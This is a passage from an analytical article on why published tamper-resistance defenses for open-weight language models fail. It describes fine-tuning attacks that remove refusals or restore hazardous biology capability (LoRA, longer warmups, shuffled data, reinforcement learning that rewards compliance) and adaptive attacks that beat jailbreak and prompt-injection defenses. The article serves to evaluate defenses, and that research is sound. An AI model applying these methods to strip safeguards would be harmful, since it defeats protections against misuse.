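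Most of the attacks in the table train the model to imitate finished answers. Wallace and colleagues also differed in mainly using reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and the training program rewards the successful ones. The formula above would underestimate the compute this requires because it leaves out the compute used to generate the attempts.

Removing refusals was a small part of Wallace and colleagues' project. They added a training stage that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. With light tuning, the refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model maintained its performance on a difficult science test. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and collected specialized questions, including the WMDP biology and chemistry sets.

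Most of the tests in the table stop once a safeguard has been removed. Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous the model could become after that. On four internal biology tests, the trained model beat OpenAI's o3, a closed model, by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It was also still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model, with web browsing. OpenAI did not give the rival models the same training, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with them.

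The study also gives some evidence about mild data filtering. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model whose training did not include that reduction, to stop refusing. The two then had similar biology scores, in line with their similar general ability. Halving a dataset still leaves many examples to learn from, so this result does not contradict the stronger findings for *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter removed every flagged document.

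Requiring a lot of compute per attack also protects less than it seems to, because once one attacker has retrained a model and shared the weights, everyone else can download them. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models.

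## Why attacks fitted to the defense overturn published claims

Larger attack budgets explain only some of the failures. The learning rate schedule that reliably broke TAR used as much compute as the one that sometimes failed to break it, and RepNoise failed under its developers' own attack once Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples. Other explanations each fit part of the evidence: the order in which defenders and attackers act, the narrow range of attacks used to train the defenses, and the way developers report their results.

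### The attacker chooses last

A developer has to finish the defense before release and cannot change the weights afterwards. The attacker has the finished model, and usually the paper and code that describe the defense, before choosing the training data, schedule and length of the attack. Zloczower and colleagues call this a structural asymmetry.

An inequality shows how this affects published results. Let $H(a)$ be the model's harmfulness after attack $a$, $T$ the set of attacks the developer tested, and $A$ the set of all attacks the durability claim covers. Then

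$$\operatorname*{mean}_{a \in T} H(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in T} H(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} H(a)$$

A worst-case claim is about the quantity on the right. Developers can measure only the other two, so any error in their results, other than random error, makes the defense look stronger than it is. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe the same imbalance in terms of effort, since an attacker has to find only one way around a defense, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

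Moving last gives the attacker an advantage against every open-weight model, but it doesn't determine how large that advantage is. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* held out much longer than models with other defenses, even though the attacker moved last there too.

Many of the successful attacks made little use of knowledge about the defense. Qi and colleagues fitted one attack to TAR by adding a longer warmup after seeing a spike in its early gradients. Other changes that worked, such as shuffling the examples, using a standard training program or switching to LoRA, required no such knowledge. Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of their attack, so that nobody could attribute the results to a defense-specific trick. The defended models became more harmful in all 72 runs. Attacks fitted to those six defenses would probably do even better.

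### What the defenses train against

Zloczower and colleagues argue that the defenses share a deeper limitation. They sort fifteen defenses, twelve of them published since 2025, into four templates according to the loss that the developer minimizes. Every template includes an ordinary alignment loss, $L_{\text{align}}$, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and handles harmless ones well. The templates differ in what they add to this loss to prepare the model for an attack.

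Vaccine, VAA, SAM-based unlearning and three other defenses prepare for a bounded disturbance:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$$

The developer looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the alignment loss low even after the most damaging change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$. Depending on the defense, $\delta$ applies to the weights or to the activations. The second term, $L_c$, is the loss on ordinary tasks, which keeps the model useful. The template does not cover changes larger than those in $\Delta$, but an attacker can still make them, because fine-tuning adds up small updates and the total can exceed the developer's bound.

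If this were the whole explanation, these defenses should hold at first and fail once the weights had moved far enough. Most of the curves don't clearly show this pattern, because harmfulness usually rose about as early as in the undefended model. The protected region may have been so small that the attack moved the weights out of it almost at once, but we can't tell from the curves, which plot the amount of training and not the distance the weights moved. VAA on Zephyr is also hard to fit to this explanation, because it kept harmfulness low for all three passes.

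RepNoise belongs to a template that tries to remove harmful information:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta; D_h)$$

Here $L_h$ is the loss on harmful answers, which the developer raises, and $R_{\text{purge}}$ penalizes any usable structure in the activations for a set of harmful examples, $D_h$. The developer can purge only the structure that those examples bring out at the time, so the penalty doesn't cover other kinds of harmful text or features that the model forms during the attack.

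Zloczower and colleagues tested no defense of this kind, but evidence from other studies fits their account well. Attacks using questions from a different dataset quickly undid RepNoise until its developers added similar questions to the defense training. Deeb and Roger's retraining results suggest a more basic failure, that the method had not removed the information even for the examples it trained on.

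TAR, Booster and CTRAP are among the defenses that simulate an attack:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; D_h)$$

The training program attacks a copy of the model, producing weights $\theta'$, and the penalty $R$ is high when the attacked copy lacks some property the developer wants. For TAR, that property is high entropy or a preference for refusals. For CTRAP, it is uselessness, meaning that the attacked copy answers general dialogue with a fixed error token. Booster and CTRAP simulate a single attack step, and TAR simulates up to 64. Training does not simulate longer attacks, or attacks that use other data, schedules or ways of updating the weights.

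Making TAR's simulated attacks longer would address only part of the problem. TAR withstood one attack for about 500 steps, nearly eight times the length of its simulated attacks, but failed against LoRA and a longer warmup, which the simulated attacks did not include.

SEAM and SDD tie harmful progress to a loss of general ability:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta; D_h, D_c)$$

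The coupling term depends on both harmful examples and ordinary ones, $D_c$. SEAM's version makes the gradients of the two losses point in opposing directions. To see why this should hurt an attacker, let $g_h$ be the gradient of the harmful loss and $g_c$ the gradient of the ordinary loss. A small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the harmful loss changes the ordinary loss by about

$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\, g_h \cdot g_c$$

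When the gradients oppose each other, their product is negative, so the ordinary loss rises and the model becomes less useful as it becomes more harmful.

This holds for an attacker who follows the harmful gradient alone, from weights where the two gradients still oppose each other. Unless they are exactly opposite, some other direction lowers both losses, and an attacker who also trains on ordinary text may find it. Zloczower and colleagues used only harmful examples, so they did not test this possibility. Kuo and colleagues avoided the coupling by attacking SEAM without training. SDD's coupling did have an effect in *TamperBench*, where training on 50 harmful examples reduced the model's general ability. But in the longer runs on Llama 3.1, the SDD model ended nearly as harmful as the undefended one.

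In all four templates, the protective terms are in the developer's loss, but the attacker trains with a different loss that contains only terms the attacker chose. This difference explains well why none of these defenses comes with a guarantee, but it is less useful for predicting which attack will succeed or how soon. The boundaries between the templates are also loose. AntiDote, a defense that trains against LoRA updates generated by another network, appears under bounded disturbance in the paper's tables and under simulated attack in its text. A defense can also protect a model against attacks it wasn't trained on, as TAR did for a few hundred steps.

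### What an average conceals

A developer's headline figure may obscure a successful attack even when the tests include one. In the notes to their code release, Tamirisa and colleagues describe TAR as the first defense to withstand "a significant number of open-weight fine-tuning attacks". The original paper's main result was an average over 28 attacks on the biosecurity model. Qi and colleagues object that these are mostly variations of one attack. Twenty used the same biology dataset with different learning rates, optimizers, schedules and batch sizes, and the other eight used three other datasets. Only two of the 28 used LoRA, which was the most effective method.

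Suppose that 26 attacks leave a model's WMDP accuracy at 25% and two LoRA attacks restore it to 60%. The average is

$$\frac{26 \times 25\% + 2 \times 60\%}{28} = 27.5\%$$

In the summary, the model seems barely better than guessing, but the attacker has one that scores 60%. If the tester adds 28 more variations of the failed attack, the average drops to 26.25%, although the defense is no stronger. If the tester instead averages the results within each method and then averages the two methods, the result is 42.5%. The reported average can therefore vary widely for the same attacks, depending on how the tester groups them. Qi and colleagues accept that average performance can be useful, but they want the statistics to account for such clusters and more emphasis on the worst case.

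Averaging explains how TAR's headline result could be so favorable even though its authors had disclosed that LoRA broke the defense. It can't explain the RepNoise result, because the RepNoise authors used one seed and had little to average. Reporting the worst case also wouldn't have exposed the fault in TAR's data loader.

Developers also choose their own tests. Hossain and colleagues compared the original evaluations of four defenses (TAR, Vaccine, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training) and found that none of three common safety measures was used in more than one evaluation. They also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, whereas in tests by outside researchers the best defenses withstood several hundred. Stephen Casper worked on both papers, so this is one group's reading of the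 literature, but the retests of TAR are consistent with it.

### The same pattern in earlier defenses

Researchers in machine learning security had seen such reversals before. An adversarial example is an input, often an image, that an attacker has changed very slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Developers have proposed many defenses, and other researchers have repeatedly broken them by adapting the attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, followed Athalye and colleagues with tests of newer defenses:

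| Study | What the defenses protect against | Defenses tested | Defenses broken |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | Adversarial examples | 9 | 6 completely, 1 partially |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Adversarial examples | 13 | 13, at least partially |
| Nasr and colleagues | Jailbreaks and prompt injections | 12 | 12, most with success rates above 90% |

Athalye and colleagues attacked defenses accepted at a leading conference in 2018, keeping each attack within the limits stated in the defense's paper. Seven of the defenses relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. An attacker on an image classifier follows a gradient to find the most damaging change to the image, and these defenses made the gradient useless. The damaging changes still existed, and the researchers found them by approximating the gradient, averaging over the defense's randomness or reformulating the problem.

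They also list warning signs of such a defense, one of which is that an attacker with less access does better than one with more. TAR showed a similar pattern. LoRA did better than full training with the same data, learning rate, batch size and number of steps, even though full training can make any weight change that LoRA can. This suggests that full training was failing to find a change that existed, though the same learning rate can have different effects in the two methods. The published results were therefore already a sign that TAR was obstructing the attacker's training more than removing knowledge.

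By 2020, nearly all new defenses against adversarial examples came with tests that their authors called adaptive, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defenses they examined. The original authors had often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defense without refitting it to their own. The new attacks were generally simpler than the ones they replaced and required no new techniques. In several defenses, the models were trained on adversarial examples from a weak attack and failed against stronger ones. The same thing can happen to any language model defense that relies on a simulated attack.

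No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. If they are right, an automatic search like the one in *TamperBench* can show that a defense is weak, but a defense that survives the search must still be tested against an attack designed by someone who has studied how it works.

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defenses for language models against jailbreaks, which come from the user, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads, such as an email. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses. Two of them, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change the prompt to keep the model focused on the user's task. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but an automatic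 search that adapted its attacks to each defense succeeded more than 95% of the time. The team also ran a contest with over 500 participants, whose attacks succeeded in every scenario.

Three of the twelve defenses, including circuit breaking, train a model on known attacks in the hope that it will resist new ones. All three failed, which suggests that adding LoRA to TAR's simulated attacks might do little against attacks the developers had not thought of, even if it made the model resist LoRA attacks.

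These studies are not a random sample of defenses or researchers. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, and Nicholas Carlini worked on all three studies in the table and the retest by Qi and colleagues. But other researchers can check whether an attack works. Tramèr and colleagues released their code and contacted the team behind each defense. One team didn't respond, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks were effective.

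Some defenses have held. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples produced by a strong attack, was among the nine defenses Athalye and colleagues tested, and they could not invalidate its claims. The defended model still classified 47% of a set of small images correctly under attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which reviews later work, describes the method as still robust in practice. But adversarial training scales poorly to larger models, does not protect against other kinds of attack and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Certified defenses offer a mathematical guarantee, but usually only for changes too small for a person to notice, and they need a lot of computation.

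### Where the comparison is weak

Adversarial training on images has an advantage over TAR because attackers and defenders in that research typically agree on how much each pixel may change. A developer can therefore train against something close to the strongest attack within that limit. Researchers have not agreed on a limit for changes to a language model's weights. The attacker only has to keep the model useful, which still leaves an enormous range of possible changes. Tamper resistance is harder in this respect, so the partial success of adversarial training on images is only mildly encouraging.

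"Broken" also means something different in the two fields. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power to test whether a defense works at all, not how hard it is to defeat. For open-weight models, how hard it is to defeat is the main question. Someone with enough data and compute can teach a model almost anything, so every removal defense fails against an unlimited attacker. Breaking twelve defenses out of twelve does not show how much data and compute a weight-tampering attack should take.

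Nasr and colleagues suggest a minimum standard, under which a defense is not secure through computational difficulty if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in 24 hours. The successful attacks on RepNoise and TAR whose compute is known would each take less than two hours on a single H100, so neither defense comes close to meeting this standard.

The comparison with image classifiers is least informative about data filtering, so the long record of failed image defenses is weak evidence that filtering will fail too. An image classifier needs the information that lets it tell a dog from a cat, so a defense can only make that information harder to exploit. But a language model can be useful for most purposes without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses.

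### What the defenders can fairly claim

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that RepNoise and TAR may make attacks take more effort in some cases, and that later versions might do better. This extra effort is more useful as a defense when every attacker has to repeat it. Finding the right warmup for TAR took expertise, but anyone who reads the result can now copy the setting. When an attack works only one time in five, however, every attacker needs extra runs. Even that matters less once an attacker publishes a retrained model.

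Some of these defenses might still meet the more modest goal of protecting against accidents. A company adapting a model to its own customers will not run an attack five times and keep the most harmful result, so an average over ordinary settings is the right statistic for such users. Qi and colleagues say that improvement on this goal would still count as progress. But a defense may not meet even this goal. Training on harmless text undid both circuit breaking and RepNoise, although in RepNoise's case the researchers had used examples known to weaken refusals. Developers who want to claim protection against accidents need to test for it separately.

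A developer can also limit the claim. Qi and colleagues recommend stating whether a defense covers harmless changes, a restricted set of changes or any attack, then testing it within those limits with attacks designed to break it. Tamirisa and colleagues moved in this direction when they replaced "thousands of steps" with "hundreds of steps" in their abstract. The new wording still refers to fine-tuning in general, though, so it covers a few hundred steps of LoRA or of training with a long warmup. A limited claim is informative only if any successful attack within its limits would refute it. If a developer narrows the claim after each failure until it covers only the attacks the model survived, it can't be used to predict whether the model will survive the next one.

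Tamirisa and colleagues corrected their checkpoint and revised their tests, conceding much of the criticism but defending a smaller claim. Domenic Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, went further and now argues that even the true absence of information from a model does not guarantee slow recovery.

Booster's developers, by contrast, described the known failures of RepNoise and TAR as corner cases. That is hard to accept for an open-weight model, since shuffled data, LoRA and a warmup are routine in fine-tuning. It is more reasonable for the companies Booster was mainly designed to help, which fine-tune models on their own servers and can see what customers upload. These companies control the training program, the schedule and the number of steps, so an attacker can't adjust them to defeat the defense.
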